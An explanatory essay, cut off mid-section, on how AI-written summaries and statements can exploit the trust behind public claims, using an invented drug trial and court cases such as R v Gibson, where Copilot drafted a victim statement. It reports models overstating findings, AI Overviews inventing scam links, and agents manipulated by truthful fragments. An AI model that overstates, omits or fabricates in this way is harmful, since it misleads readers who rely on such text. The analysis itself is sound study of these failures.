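# How large language models can exploit the trust behind public claims, and how to check for it

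## What makes a public claim trustworthy

A public claim is a statement made to an audience, most of whom cannot check it. Examples include a health ministry's advice about a drug and a lawyer's account of an earlier judgment. People accept such claims on trust because somebody observed something, somebody else reasoned from it, and an institution put its name to the result. A large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more, can now write, shorten or select the words at any point between the observation and the audience. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that such models curate the information people receive, often in place of a search engine. This is usually called AI-mediated communication, in which an AI system writes, edits, summarises or selects what one party tells another. Its particular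 risk is that the content of a claim can change on the way while the outward signs of support stay the same.

### Taking someone's word

Philosophers use "testimony" for any case, in court or out, in which one person tells others that something is so and invites them to believe it on the speaker's word. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady on how little most people have checked of what they know. They have not surveyed the world's geography, read a fair sample of their country's laws, or made the observations that show the lights in the sky to be distant bodies. A person who believed only what she had verified would have to give up nearly all of history, medicine and law. David Hume thought that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from other people's reports, and that human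 life could not do without it. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, cites Hume's remark to show how widely philosophers agree that testimony is an important source of knowledge, though they disagree about how and when it works.

Philosophers disagree about what reasons a hearer needs to be justified in believing a speaker. Reductionists, whose view goes back to Hume, hold that she needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not themselves rest on testimony. Without this requirement, they argue, she could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger merely because she knew nothing against him. Non-reductionists follow Thomas Reid in holding that a hearer may presume that what people tell her is true unless she has an unanswered reason for doubt. They argue that the reductionist requirement leads to a regress, since checking whether Alice is reliable usually means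 asking Bill, and checking Bill means asking Carly. They add that small children learn from parents whose reliability they cannot assess, and that a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems right to believe the answer. Jennifer Lackey and others defend hybrid views, on which the hearer needs only enough reason of her own to make trust not irrational, but the speaker must in fact be reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as unsettled.

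An editor or a judge doesn't have to settle whether believing a speaker requires positive reasons or only the absence of reasons for doubt. Both camps agree that a reason for doubt suspends the right to believe until someone answers it, and a person whose job is to vet claims will usually want positive reasons anyway. Deciding where to look for them is harder. Work in social psychology suggests that people are not very good at telling, in a given case, whether a speaker is saying something false, although other empirical work disputes this. If the finding holds, studying the speaker's manner is a poor check, and it is better to examine the support for the claim.

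In one of Lackey's examples, a teacher who rejects evolution for religious reasons still teaches her class, from sound textbooks, that modern humans descend from *Homo erectus*. She does not know this, because she does not believe it, but Lackey argues that her pupils can come to know it from her. Critics have replied by refining the principle Lackey attacks, that a speaker can pass on only knowledge she has. But if Lackey is right, a claim can be worth believing even when the last person to state it had no grasp of it, provided the earlier sources were good and the claim was passed on without error. This matters for text from a language model, even though philosophers dispute whether AI output is testimony.

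### The four supports

*Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2026) describes public assertions as resting on a scaffold of testimony, inference, institutional certification and tacit trust. A scaffolded claim is therefore a public claim whose credibility depends on these four things.

In an invented example, a manufacturer funds a trial of its own drug in 240 hospital inpatients over the age of 65. The drug cuts the median stay from 6.0 days to 5.4, but it brings no benefit in the 60 patients with kidney disease. A ministry later repeats the finding in a public notice, which an official drafts from an AI-written summary of the trial.

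The claim relies on testimony from ward staff, who recorded when each patient went home, from the investigators, who reported the results, and from the ministry, which now tells the public. It also relies on inference. The investigators reasoned from individual stays to a difference between two medians, and from that difference to the drug as its cause. Anyone who applies the result to older inpatients in other hospitals makes a further inference. The steps that lead from first-hand evidence to a claim form its inferential chain, and a reader of the notice sees only the final claim.

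Institutional certification is a body's signal that a claim has passed its checks. Here, the ministry's imprint is that signal. If a journal published the trial, its peer review is another, but it applies to the journal article rather than the ministry's notice. Tacit trust is reliance that nobody states or examines. A hospital pharmacist who reads the notice will probably assume, without being told, that somebody at the ministry opened the trial report and that the saving is large enough to matter (it is 0.6 of a day, about 14 hours). She will probably also assume that the ministry would have mentioned it if the drug had done nothing for a quarter of the patients.

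People base such assumptions on cues, which can mislead even careful people. Porter (2024), in *Manufacturing the Illusion of Epistemic Trustworthiness*, starts from an influential model of trust by the management researchers Mayer and colleagues, in which people decide whom to rely on by looking for ability, integrity and benevolence towards themselves. Porter argues that a manipulator can fake the appearance of each, and that this works on competent people because nobody has time to investigate every source and everybody needs some quick test. His manipulators are human beings who want something, but the ministry's notice shows that the same test can also fail when nobody is faking anything. The notice's official imprint suggests ability, its origin in a public health body suggests benevolence, and its sober prose suggests integrity, whether or not anyone read the trial.

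### Commitment and entitlement

The four supports explain why a claim is believable. Describing what goes wrong when the claim's wording no longer matches them requires two more ideas, commitment and entitlement, from the philosopher Robert Brandom. On his account, a speaker who asserts something makes a public commitment to defend it if someone challenges it, or else withdraw it. Entitlement is the right to make a claim, or to rely on one, because it has adequate support. A speaker can commit herself to more than she is entitled to, because asserting a claim doesn't guarantee that it has that support.

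Suppose the ministry's notice reads "The drug shortens hospital stays in older patients." By publishing it, the ministry commits itself to a benefit for older inpatients in general, including those with kidney disease. The trial entitles the ministry to claim only a modest average difference in one group of 240 patients, with no benefit found among the 60 with kidney disease. The trial doesn't entitle anyone to claim that the drug cannot help people with kidney disease either, since a sample of 60 could have missed a small benefit. The ministry has therefore committed itself to an answer about these patients without being entitled to one in either direction.

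The gap matters because other people rely on the claim. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies Brandom's ideas to language models and traces what follows when an assertion is stronger than the speaker's entitlement to make it. Readers may treat the inflated claim as a sound premise, so their conclusions also lack adequate support, and the original speaker will never have to answer for those conclusions. The pharmacist recommends the drug for an 80-year-old with failing kidneys, and a hospital manager plans next winter's beds around shorter stays. Both reason well from what they read, and neither could easily find out that the claim they started from was unsound.

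Some philosophers hold what they call the assurance view of testimony, on which telling somebody something means guaranteeing to her that it is true, and the guarantee is part of what justifies her belief. Lackey objects that if Evelyn overhears your friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open, she has received no guarantee, yet her belief seems exactly as well founded as yours. As an argument about evidence, this is hard to answer, because a promise to stand behind a claim doesn't make it more likely to be true unless the speaker has support to produce. But the promise does settle who has to produce that support, and a reader of a public notice needs both the support and somebody who must supply it on request.

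### Why echo chambers and misinformation do not explain it

Moldoveanu and Baum argue that an account of unreliable public information needs to explain how speakers exploit the commitments and entitlements that normally make a scaffolded claim trustworthy. The usual explanations are that people live in bubbles or echo chambers, or that falsehoods spread faster than corrections. Moldoveanu and Baum consider these inadequate when speakers have both the incentive and the means to distort, colour, omit or fabricate information. Such speakers can also under-specify a claim, wording it so vaguely that hearers infer more than the speaker would have to defend.

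The drug case is a fair test of this, using the definitions in Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*. An epistemic bubble is a social structure that leaves out relevant voices, often with no ill intent, as when somebody gets the news from friends who share her politics. Exposure to the missing voices can burst it. An echo chamber is a community whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, because they have learned to regard outsiders as dishonest or incompetent. They therefore dismiss new evidence that comes from outsiders.

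The pharmacist may be in neither a bubble nor an echo chamber. She reads widely and doesn't distrust rival sources. She is misled because a single source that she has good reason to trust leaves something out, and reading more sources will help only if one of them happens to mention kidney disease. Her case is closer to an echo chamber than to a bubble, because echo chambers, as Nguyen describes them, also involve manipulated trust. But members of an echo chamber trust insiders too much and outsiders too little, while the pharmacist's trust in the ministry is ordinary and, for most of its notices, probably deserved.

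People can be misled by content that contains nothing false. This is a problem for the third diagnosis, which treats misinformation as a kind of pollution and proposes to filter out false content. *COVID-19 Misinformation and Disinformation on Social Networks* (2020) describes disinformation of this kind, which recasts a subject so that existing misinformation looks stronger. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), researchers gave 14 models only true fragments of information about public events, and all 14 came to accept unsupported stories with high confidence. The researchers call this failure narrative overfitting and link it to a human habit of arranging incomplete events into a coherent story and then believing the causes in that story. The result shows that a listener can reach an unsupported belief without being told anything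 false, but the experiment tested only models and did not measure how far human readers would go the same way.

A fact-checker who compared the ministry's sentence with the trial might well pass it, because older patients in the trial did, as a group, go home sooner. She would be checking whether the sentence is true, but the problem is what readers will think it covers.

### What trust consists of, and what silence tells

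Earlier work by Moldoveanu and Baum explains precisely why a reader should take a sentence to cover something it does not mention. *Knowledge, Trust, Security and Covertness In Massively Distributed Social Platforms* (2021) divides trust into trust in a speaker's integrity and trust in her competence. In its notation, AkP means "A knows P" and BaP means "B asserts P", where P is any proposition that matters to the dealings between A and B.

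Trust in integrity means that A knows that B would assert P if and only if B knew P:

Ak(BkP ↔ BaP)

Trust in competence means that A knows that B would know P if P were true:

Ak(P is true → BkP)

In words, the two researchers also give the second definition as "if and only if", but their symbols have an arrow in only one direction. The mismatch is harmless in their system because they define knowledge so that nobody can know a falsehood, which implies the missing direction. It would matter to anyone who replaced "know" with "believe", since a source who believed every truth and many falsehoods would pass the one-way test.

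The double arrow in the definition of integrity does more than rule out lying. Read from right to left, it means that B asserts only what B knows. Read from left to right, it means that whatever B knows, B asserts. So when B has not asserted P, A may conclude that B does not know P. Moldoveanu and Baum illustrate this with a proposition about B himself: "B does not trust A." B knows his own attitude, and it plainly matters to both of them. If A trusts B's integrity and B never says that he distrusts her, she can infer that he trusts her. Where the proposition concerns something other than the speaker's own mind, trust in competence carries the conclusion further:

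1. B has not asserted P.
2. If B knew P, B would have asserted it (integrity). So B does not know P.
3. If P were true, B would know it (competence). So P is not true.

Suppose a drug brought no benefit to patients with kidney disease, but a ministry's notice about the drug doesn't mention this. A pharmacist who trusts the ministry assumes it would have mentioned any exception it knew of, so she concludes that there is none. She would hold the same false belief if the notice had said that the drug works in kidney patients too. Omitting something readers would expect to be told can therefore mislead them as effectively as a false statement. An omission is also harder to catch, because there is no false sentence to check against the source.

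She is unlikely to ask, either, and a distinction in the same paper explains why. A person who is ignorant of something knows that she does not know it and so asks questions, while a person in what Moldoveanu and Baum call oblivion pays the matter no attention at all. In their example, Alan emails Betty with a blind copy to her boss. Betty watches for signs of a blind copy if she suspects there may be one, but she is not on her guard if the possibility never crosses her mind. The smoother sentence leaves the pharmacist oblivious, whereas a notice that read "results varied between groups of patients" would leave her ignorant and probably send her to the trial report.

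These definitions are heavily idealised. No speaker asserts every relevant thing she knows, and no source registers every truth. A hearer seldom knows that a source is reliable; at best she has fair grounds for thinking so. Trust in the model is all or nothing, and it passes undiminished along a chain of speakers, which we should not expect among real speakers. Moldoveanu and Baum also describe a weaker form of trust, in which a hearer trusts that what people say is true but not that it is the whole truth. She then cannot conclude from silence that there was nothing to tell.

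How reliable an inference from silence is in practice depends on the source. In *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) defend some of these inferences, building on conditions that the philosopher Sanford Goldberg proposed. A source must reliably track the matter and make its findings available, and enough time must have passed for word to arrive. The hearer must have heard nothing and be in a position to notice any report that came. Because news often passes through several people, the evidence must also get beyond whoever first collected it. Even when these conditions are met, the inference holds in a high proportion of cases but not all.

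The ministry fails the first condition on that list. The trial's investigators did track patients with kidney disease. But if the AI-written summary lacked the exception and the official read nothing else, he could not have reported it, so his silence is no evidence about those patients. A reader could not distinguish it from the silence of an official who had read the whole trial and found nothing to add. Anyone judging the notice can ask whether the speaker would have known of an exception and whether he would have mentioned it, but cannot answer either question from the text alone.

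### Deliberate, careless and unintended

The word "exploit" suggests a purpose, and the kidney result could have dropped out of the ministry's notice without one.

Someone could have left the result out on purpose. Somebody at the manufacturer might have circulated a summary without it, expecting readers to assume there was no problem. An official might have seen the exception and cut it because the announcement read better without it. Either would be deliberate exploitation, because the person knows what the audience will infer, knows that the inference is unsupported, and stands to gain from it.

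Carelessness would produce the same notice. The official copies the summary without opening the trial report, but nobody wants the public to believe anything false, so this is negligence rather than deception. He is still at fault because the ministry's imprint signals a check that he did not make.

The summary itself may contain an error that no one intended. *Saying More Than They Know* describes a structural bias in language models toward prose that is more assertive than its support justifies, and attributes no intention to anyone. This is plausible because models learn from text in which confident general sentences are common, and can produce such a sentence whether or not this particular trial supports it. Their developers did not aim at that result, and the person who requested the summary may have asked only for brevity.

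The histories can also combine. An overconfident summary does little public harm until somebody publishes it without reading it, and a person who has noticed the bias can exploit it deliberately. Readers can't tell from the finished notice which of these things happened. The evidence would be earlier drafts, the prompt given to the model, correspondence, and whether the official had the trial report open. In the invented case, nobody has shown deception. The manufacturer's funding gives it a motive, which is a reason to look harder but doesn't prove deception. Negligence is enough to explain what the ministry did.

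Porter makes a similar distinction about audiences. People come to hold theories that contradict established knowledge through intellectual vices such as gullibility, honest mistakes in difficult research, or manipulation by others, and often through a mixture of these. A false public belief about the drug would therefore not show that anybody had planted it.

It also matters little whether a machine was involved. An overworked official summarising the trial by hand could have left out the same 60 patients. A patient with kidney disease who takes the drug because of the notice is equally misinformed whether a person or a machine left them out, and whether or not it was deliberate. The ministry owes her the same correction in each case, though intent affects what else it owes and who should face a penalty.

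## Finding who is answerable for an AI-written claim

The first check on a public claim is to find its answerable speaker, an identifiable person or body that readers can question about the claim and require to correct it. A ministry that publishes a misleading notice, for example, owes its readers a correction, but they need someone at the ministry whom they can ask for it. A newspaper article with a byline usually passes this check immediately. Text from a language model often fails it, because the model can produce a finished, confident-sounding sentence before anyone has decided to take responsibility for it.

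### Assertions without an asserter

"The drug shortens hospital stays in older patients" has the form of an assertion because it makes a factual claim without hedging and appears where readers expect information. Readers take that form as a sign that somebody has accepted the commitment that goes with an assertion. The sign was fairly dependable when only people could write such sentences. Exceptions included an actor's lines and the examples in a grammar book, but the setting usually made it clear that nobody was asserting them.

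A language model weakens the sign because it can produce a sentence without anyone believing it or agreeing to defend it. It generates text by choosing one likely word or part of a word after another, based on the text so far and patterns from its training. Suppose an official pastes the sentence about the drug into a notice without reading it. The ministry takes on the commitment by publishing it, whether or not anyone there meant to. But a pharmacist who phones to ask which older patients the trial covered will find nobody who has thought about the question.

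### Is generated text testimony?

*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, an essay about the models of 2025, argues that nobody is answerable for a generated sentence in the way a writer is for her own. Readers, the essay says, want access to the thinking behind a writer's words, and they want her to stake some reputation on what she asserts so that they can learn how far to trust her on each subject. They may also want to ask her for examples and definitions, or ask which possibilities she rejected and which points she is least sure of. On this view, a person who publishes a generated sentence as though somebody had written it leaves readers with nothing to engage with.

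The essay argues that the right way to interpret a text, and to deal with the person who published it, depends on the process that produced it. This is its reply to the objection that identical words must affect a reader identically, whoever or whatever produced them. The reply is convincing for a reader who needs to go beyond the text, as the pharmacist does when she telephones, but less so for one who will never ask anything and only needs the sentence to be true. People rely on thermometers, which have no reputation to lose, because somebody has tested them. A model's answers could likewise be good evidence on a subject where somebody had measured how often they were right. The reader would then be trusting an instrument rather than taking anyone's word, and the person to question would be whoever did the measuring.

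The essay also questions people's reasons for publishing generated text. It argues that if the text contains something surprising that they haven't investigated, they don't know enough to publish it. If they have investigated, they could write something better themselves, and if nothing in it is surprising, it hardly needed publishing. The first point is hard to fault, but the other two have exceptions. A nurse who knows her ward thoroughly may write badly, or in her third language, and a notice of clinic hours is useful even if it surprises nobody.

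*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on what happens inside a model. It combines Brandom's account of commitment and entitlement with Wittgenstein's idea of a language game, a shared practice that gives words their meaning and sets the standard for using them correctly. People can treat a model's output much like a move in such a game by citing it as a reason, challenging it or building on it. But only the receiving side enforces correctness, only people bear accountability, and the output counts for something only because people take it up. If an official cites a generated summary in a notice, the official and the ministry are the ones committed to the summary's claims.

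Fenoglio holds that more capable models would not change this. Some models can partly predict their own behaviour, describe their trained tendencies and recognise text they produced earlier, and one line of research has found a limited and unreliable form of introspection. Fenoglio treats these findings as facts about causes inside the system, whereas undertaking a commitment requires a position among other speakers, who can challenge a claim, penalise its maker and stop accepting her word. No test of behaviour could show that a system occupies such a position. A critic may object that this settles the question by definition. Fenoglio replies that the criterion is deliberate, and leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system that position. The criterion suits an editor or a judge, whatever its philosophical merits, because she can often find out who holds the position from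 an imprint, a signature or a court rule, without deciding whether the model understands anything.

The argument that AI systems can assert things rests mainly on what they can do. Fenoglio describes a group of philosophers who hold that a sufficiently complex system could, in principle, have the capacities that moral agency requires, including rationality and normative judgment. A similar argument can be made for assertion. A chatbot answers questions, gives reasons when asked, and often produces a correction when the user points out a mistake. It may have no beliefs, but Lackey's teacher does not believe what she tells her pupils about evolution either, and Lackey thinks they still learn it from her. Many people also already accept a chatbot's factual answers much as they would a stranger's directions.

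This serious argument may well show that people can gain knowledge from a model's output, but it gives less support to the claim that the model is answerable. A chatbot's correction generally stays in the conversation where it was made. Other users who received the same wrong answer don't hear about the correction, and the next person to ask may get the wrong answer again. Someone who withdraws a claim is expected to stop repeating it and, where it matters, to tell the people she misled. Lackey's teacher works for a school, where parents can complain and a head teacher can check the textbook. People do habitually treat output as testimony, but that doesn't settle whether they are entitled to.

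Generated text may also derive from human testimony in the training material, which helps explain why models are so often right but doesn't give their output the standing of the original reports. A sentence about the drug might trace back, through many documents, to a date that a ward sister wrote down when a patient went home. She vouched for that date but not for any general statement about older patients, and perhaps nobody had vouched for such a statement before the model produced one.

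*LLM-generated text is not testimony* uses an example to show what readers lose when they can't reach the original speakers. David is inclined to shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If he questions them, he can discover that both are relying on Eve, so he has one accuser rather than two. With only a generated summary of Alice's reputation, he would have nobody to question. He could still use the summary as a lead if he then looked for the people who had dealt with her.

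A reader who commented on the essay compared language models to players in a live-action role-playing game. The players speak in character, so their statements are not their own, yet in one game they solved a real logic puzzle and worked out the rules of a partly known magic system. Pretended statements can evidently carry sound reasoning. The comparison fits a user who asks a model to write as Napoleon, since the user and anyone else who sees the request know what sort of text it is. It doesn't fit the ministry's notice, because fiction depends on the audience knowing that it is fiction. According to the essay, someone who publishes a claim cannot later say that it was never meant seriously unless the context had already made this clear. The ministry made a real assertion when it published the model's sentence as fact, even if the sentence began as a simulated one.

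The essay goes further, claiming that generated text would not be the publisher's own testimony even if models turned out to have minds. That seems too strong, because secretaries, lawyers and police officers have long written down statements for other people, who then read them and adopt them as their own. The essay also concedes that its objection weakens as a person reworks the text. A reader can investigate whether the publisher has adopted the words as her own.

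### Adoption, knowledge and follow-up questions

The person judging a claim needs to know whether a named person accepts the text as their own, whether that person knew enough to do so, and whether they can answer follow-up questions.

A person adopts a text by reading its final form and accepting it as their own claim. The Civil Justice Council's interim report for consultation, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), comes close to making adoption sufficient for some documents in the civil courts of England and Wales. The Council, which advises on civil procedure there, proposed that a written legal argument should need no declaration about AI if it bears the name of the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. One reason was that legal software now includes so much AI that it may soon be difficult to tell when and how a lawyer has used it. The Council also worried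 that naming the tool might appear to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the tool.

Some courts elsewhere do require disclosure. The Council cites a federal district in Texas, where a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on its first page. The notice is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether anyone has checked the brief. A named lawyer who has read the brief and will defend it gives the judge more assurance, even if the lawyer never mentions the software.

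Whether a named person can answer for a text depends on what the text claims to report. A lawyer can check and defend a draft written by a colleague or a machine, because her argument rests on statutes and documents that the other side can also read. A witness reports what she saw, heard or felt, and nobody else can supply that. The Civil Justice Council therefore proposed that lawyers declare that AI had not generated the content of trial witness statements, including by strengthening, diluting or merely rephrasing the witness's evidence. Its final report kept the distinction between legal argument and witness evidence. According to *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (Legal Futures, 2026), the Council recommends a declaration that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the substance of a factual witness's statement. The working group said it was concerned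 about the result of using AI rather than the use itself. The court rules would have to change to put these recommendations into effect.

Expert witnesses fall between lawyers and witnesses of fact, because an expert may properly rely on analysis produced by software. The Council wants experts to explain their use of AI in enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. Its interim report mentions *Kohls v Ellison*, a 2025 American case in which an expert used AI to draft his report and accidentally submitted misinformation. He was qualified in the field and had adopted the text, but he was careless and did not check everything he put his name to. The Council's account does not suggest deception.

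Follow-up questions test whether the person behind a text understands it. *Federal Judge Bans Lawyers From Using AI to Answer Questions in Court* (Agraz, 2026) describes a hearing in Illinois on 12 November 2026 in a disability discrimination case against U.S. Steel. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel questioned the former employee's lawyer, Tom Applewhite, who repeatedly consulted an AI tool on his phone and sometimes took 20 to 30 seconds to reply. According to her order, he appeared to continue after she told him to present his own arguments. She then banned AI from oral arguments and trials in her courtroom, but still allowed lawyers to use it for written submissions. One of her concerns was whether a lawyer answering this way has time to judge the accuracy of the tool's answer.

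Applewhite said the system worked offline from ten years of legal records and made him a better lawyer. He consulted the phone in front of the judge, who declined to sanction him, so the episode doesn't show deception. Looking things up isn't wrong in itself, either. An official who tells the pharmacist "I'll read the trial report and call you tomorrow" has given a good answer, and will probably find the missing kidney result when he reads it. But if a model supplies each reply and the person passes it on, the questioner learns little about what that person understands.

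A witness's fluent answers can also mislead. Bond Solon's *Court of Appeal warns that AI use by witnesses may amount to prohibited witness coaching* discusses *R v FGD*, a 2026 English case in which a prosecution witness used AI to generate challenging questions about their own account and suggested answers. The trial judge halted the prosecution. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision but warned that such preparation can amount to prohibited coaching. The witness described it as getting ready for court, and the judges did not know what prompts had produced the material, so nobody had shown an intention to deceive. Such preparation makes cross-examination harder because a rehearsed answer may come from the witness's memory or from the model's suggestion, and the witness may no longer be able to tell which.

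### Drafting help, ghostwriting and text that nobody signs

How much these questions reveal depends on how the text was written. With drafting help, a person already has something to say and uses a tool to say it more clearly, so the writer remains answerable in the ordinary way. The Civil Justice Council sees no need for a declaration where software only corrects spelling and grammar, transcribes speech or fixes the layout. But a request to "improve" a paragraph can change a claim by making its wording stronger. If "may help some patients" comes back as "helps patients", the writer has to notice the change before she can be said to have adopted it.

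Ghostwriting means writing words that another person will present as their own. It is normal in politics, and a minister who delivers a speechwriter's account of a new policy misleads nobody about the policy. Her job is to commit the government to it, and she can defend it whether or not she chose the words. Ghostwriting causes trouble when the text is supposed to describe the speaker's own experience, because readers then treat the choice of words as evidence. "I was terrified" and "I was annoyed" describe different states of mind, and the person who was there should choose between them.

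Sometimes a claim has no name attached, as with an anonymous web page or a summary that colleagues have forwarded several times. A reader can ask whoever sent it whether they vouch for the content. If they don't, the reader has nobody's word for the claim, only whatever evidence the text mentions, and should check that evidence directly.

When a company's own chatbot or search summary makes a claim, the company can be questioned about it even though no employee read the answer. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. The Regional Court of Munich found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. It treated the summary as Google's own content rather than a list of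 other people's pages, and issued a temporary injunction. The error could have happened without intent, but the publishers had written to Google beforehand and had not received an adequate response. This is only one regional court's ruling, but the reasoning is sensible. Google was answerable for the claim because it chose to publish the summaries under its own name and could change them, even though nobody at the company had known enough to make the claim themselves.

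### The victim statement that a police officer generated

In English criminal courts, a victim personal statement lets victims explain how an offence has affected them. The judge may consider it when deciding the sentence, and under sentencing guidelines, greater harm generally means a longer one. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, describe a case in which a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, write a victim personal statement.

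Jerome Gibson was sentenced to 44 months after pleading guilty to inflicting grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a blade and two counts of damaging property. He sought permission to appeal, partly on the ground that the prosecution had relied on a statement from the victim that an officer had prepared with AI. The officer had uploaded the transcript of the victim's police interview to Copilot and asked for the most powerful statement possible, concentrating on the knife offence. In the instructions, the officer quoted the sentencing guideline, asked for a text that would place the case in the higher harm category, and said the goal was "the highest sentence" and a statement that would make a judge weep.

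The prosecution thus presented the statement as the victim's own testimony, although only the underlying facts came from her interview. The selection and emphasis followed the officer's aim, and Copilot supplied the wording. In effect, it was a police argument for a longer sentence, written in the first person as if by the victim. The Court of Appeal said that it read very much like an exercise in rhetoric or advocacy. Dolan and Hill, who are barristers, infer that the sentencing judge had recognised this too. The judge relied on only two facts, that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. The Court of Appeal was satisfied that she had said both in her interview. It concluded that the statement had not increased the sentence and rejected this ground of appeal.

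In their judgment of 22 September 2026, *R v Jerome Gibson*, the judges nonetheless called the officer's conduct "deplorable". They said that the police must never produce a witness statement by such means and that no one should rely on one in a criminal case. By then the police force had removed the officer from frontline duties and was investigating the officer's conduct in this and other cases.

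The victim's signature could have shown that she accepted the Copilot text, but it couldn't have made the officer's emphasis hers. Dolan and Hill point out that a witness need not write her own statement. Police officers routinely take an account by telephone and read it back, and lawyers may suggest relevant matters that a draft has missed. But the witness must read the statement or hear it read, sign it as true, and make the required declaration. The contents must also be her own uninfluenced evidence, limited to her factual account and free of advocacy. The victim could have answered questions about the balaclava because she was there, but if asked why the statement dwelt on one moment rather than another, she would have had to refer the court to the officer.

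The officer's intent is unusually clear because the prompt survives. It specifies the sentence the officer wanted and the emotion to produce in the judge, which negligence cannot explain. The officer deliberately shaped evidence, under the victim's name, to influence the court. There is no evidence that the officer invented any of the facts the judge relied on, and the officer may have believed that the victim deserved to see a longer sentence imposed.

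An officer who had written Gibson's victim's statement by hand with the same aim would have corrupted the evidence just as badly. In *JD Wetherspoon plc v Harris*, decided in 2013, before Copilot existed, Mr Justice Briggs criticised witness statements that lawyers had filled with argument and commentary, and held that the offending parts should be struck out. AI does make a moving statement quicker to produce, which makes it easier to do this in many cases. In October, Thorne (2026) reported in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI in court cases* that police forces in England and Wales had been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements.

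An Arizona court heard first-person testimony from someone who could not have approved it. Christopher Pelkey died in a road-rage shooting in 2021, and his family used AI to make a video in which his likeness addressed the court at the sentencing of his killer, Gabriel Paul Horcasitas. CBS News, in *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*, describes the video as probably a first in American courts. Horcasitas received ten years for manslaughter. Scottish Legal News, in *And finally… you think?*, reports that an appeal court found the video unreliable and ordered a new sentencing. According to Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, the court objected that the video carried "undue emotional weight".

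Everyone knew that Pelkey was dead and that AI had produced his message, so nobody was deceived about who was speaking, yet the Arizona sentence was overturned. The English sentence stood, even though the officer had passed the text off as the victim's. The outcomes differed because the English judge relied on two facts that the victim had really reported, whereas the Arizona judge was swayed by words that Pelkey never spoke. His sister, who created the video, told Gault that her brother's sentiment did not change. She may be right about him, and she could have told the court in her own name what she believed he would have said. The judge would then have known that the belief was hers and could have asked her why she held it.

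## Comparing the claim with its source

Once somebody accepts responsibility for a claim, the second check is to ask for its source and compare the two texts. The reader needs the source itself, because another summary may have lost the same details. An accurate sentence and a misleading one often differ by only a word or two, so comparing the texts one feature at a time is safer than skimming them for broad agreement.

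### Seven features of a finding

When a claim reports research, seven features are worth checking: who took part, how large the effect was, what the researchers compared it with, how certain they were, when they did the work, which exceptions they found and who paid. The table applies them to the ministry's notice about the invented drug trial. Suppose the trial ran in 2024 and some patients went without the drug for comparison. Suppose too that the investigators gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.1 days for the saving, roughly the range of true effects that would fit their data.

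| Feature | Trial report | Ministry's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 240 hospital inpatients over 65 | "older patients" |
| Size of effect | Median stay of 5.4 days instead of 6.0 | "shortens" |
| Compared with what | Similar patients without the drug | Nothing |
| Certainty | One trial, saving of 0.1 to 1.1 days | No qualification |
| When | 2024, in the past tense | Present tense |
| Exceptions | No benefit in 60 patients with kidney disease | None |
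| Who paid | The drug's manufacturer | Nothing |

To find material missing from the notice, a checker has to start from the trial report and look for each of its limits in the notice. If she starts from the notice and looks for support for each of its words, she will catch a wrong figure but miss the kidney patients, because the notice doesn't mention them. When a sentence is vague, she can write down the least that would make it true, then what an ordinary reader will take it to mean, and see how much they differ.

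### Distortion, omission and under-specification

Distortion means changing a source's claim, including its size, certainty or scope. "The drug cuts hospital stays by 40%" would distort the trial. The saving was 0.6 days out of 6.0, or 10%, and even the top of the confidence interval, 1.1 days, is only about 18%. Stating the false figure exploits readers' expectation that speakers assert only what they have grounds for. Few people recalculate a percentage in an official notice, because an exact number looks as if somebody looked it up. Distortion is the easiest of the three operations to prove, since nobody can defend the 40% by pointing to the trial report.

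Omission means leaving out something that the hearer would expect to be told if the speaker knew it. The notice leaves out the kidney patients and the sponsor, which exploits the reader's habit of assuming that if something wasn't mentioned, there was nothing to tell. The kidney result affects what the pharmacist should expect from the drug in a particular patient, and the manufacturer's funding affects how far she should rely on the figures before somebody independent repeats the trial.

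Under-specification means using wording so vague that readers infer more than the writer can be held to. "Shortens hospital stays" would be true if the typical patient went home an hour early. The wording exploits readers' expectation that a writer will be as specific as they need, so they assume the benefit is large enough to matter and applies to patients like their own. If the pharmacist complained, a press officer could defend the sentence word by word. The median stay did fall, the trial did measure hospital stays, the patients were all over 65, and nobody had promised a whole day or mentioned every older patient. The pharmacist could fairly reply that hospitals would be expected to read such a notice broadly, and that the ministry should answer for that reading. But she would then be arguing about what the words meant, whereas with a false figure she could simply have asked for a correction.

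One sentence can combine these operations, and arguing over which label fits is rarely worthwhile. It is more important to repair the sentence by restoring a figure, adding a missing fact or replacing a vague word with a quantity. A writer can do any of these things without being dishonest, and carelessness would explain all the faults in the ministry's notice. Deception is especially hard to establish when the wording is vague, because the writer can always say she was trying to be brief.

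### How summaries widen scientific findings

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models broaden the conclusions of the research they summarise. Ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Llama, produced 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading medical and scientific journals and 100 full medical articles. Two coders looked for three kinds of broad conclusion. One was the generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantity. For example, "children like sweets" can mean some, most or all children. The others were past results restated in the present tense and descriptions turned into recommendations.

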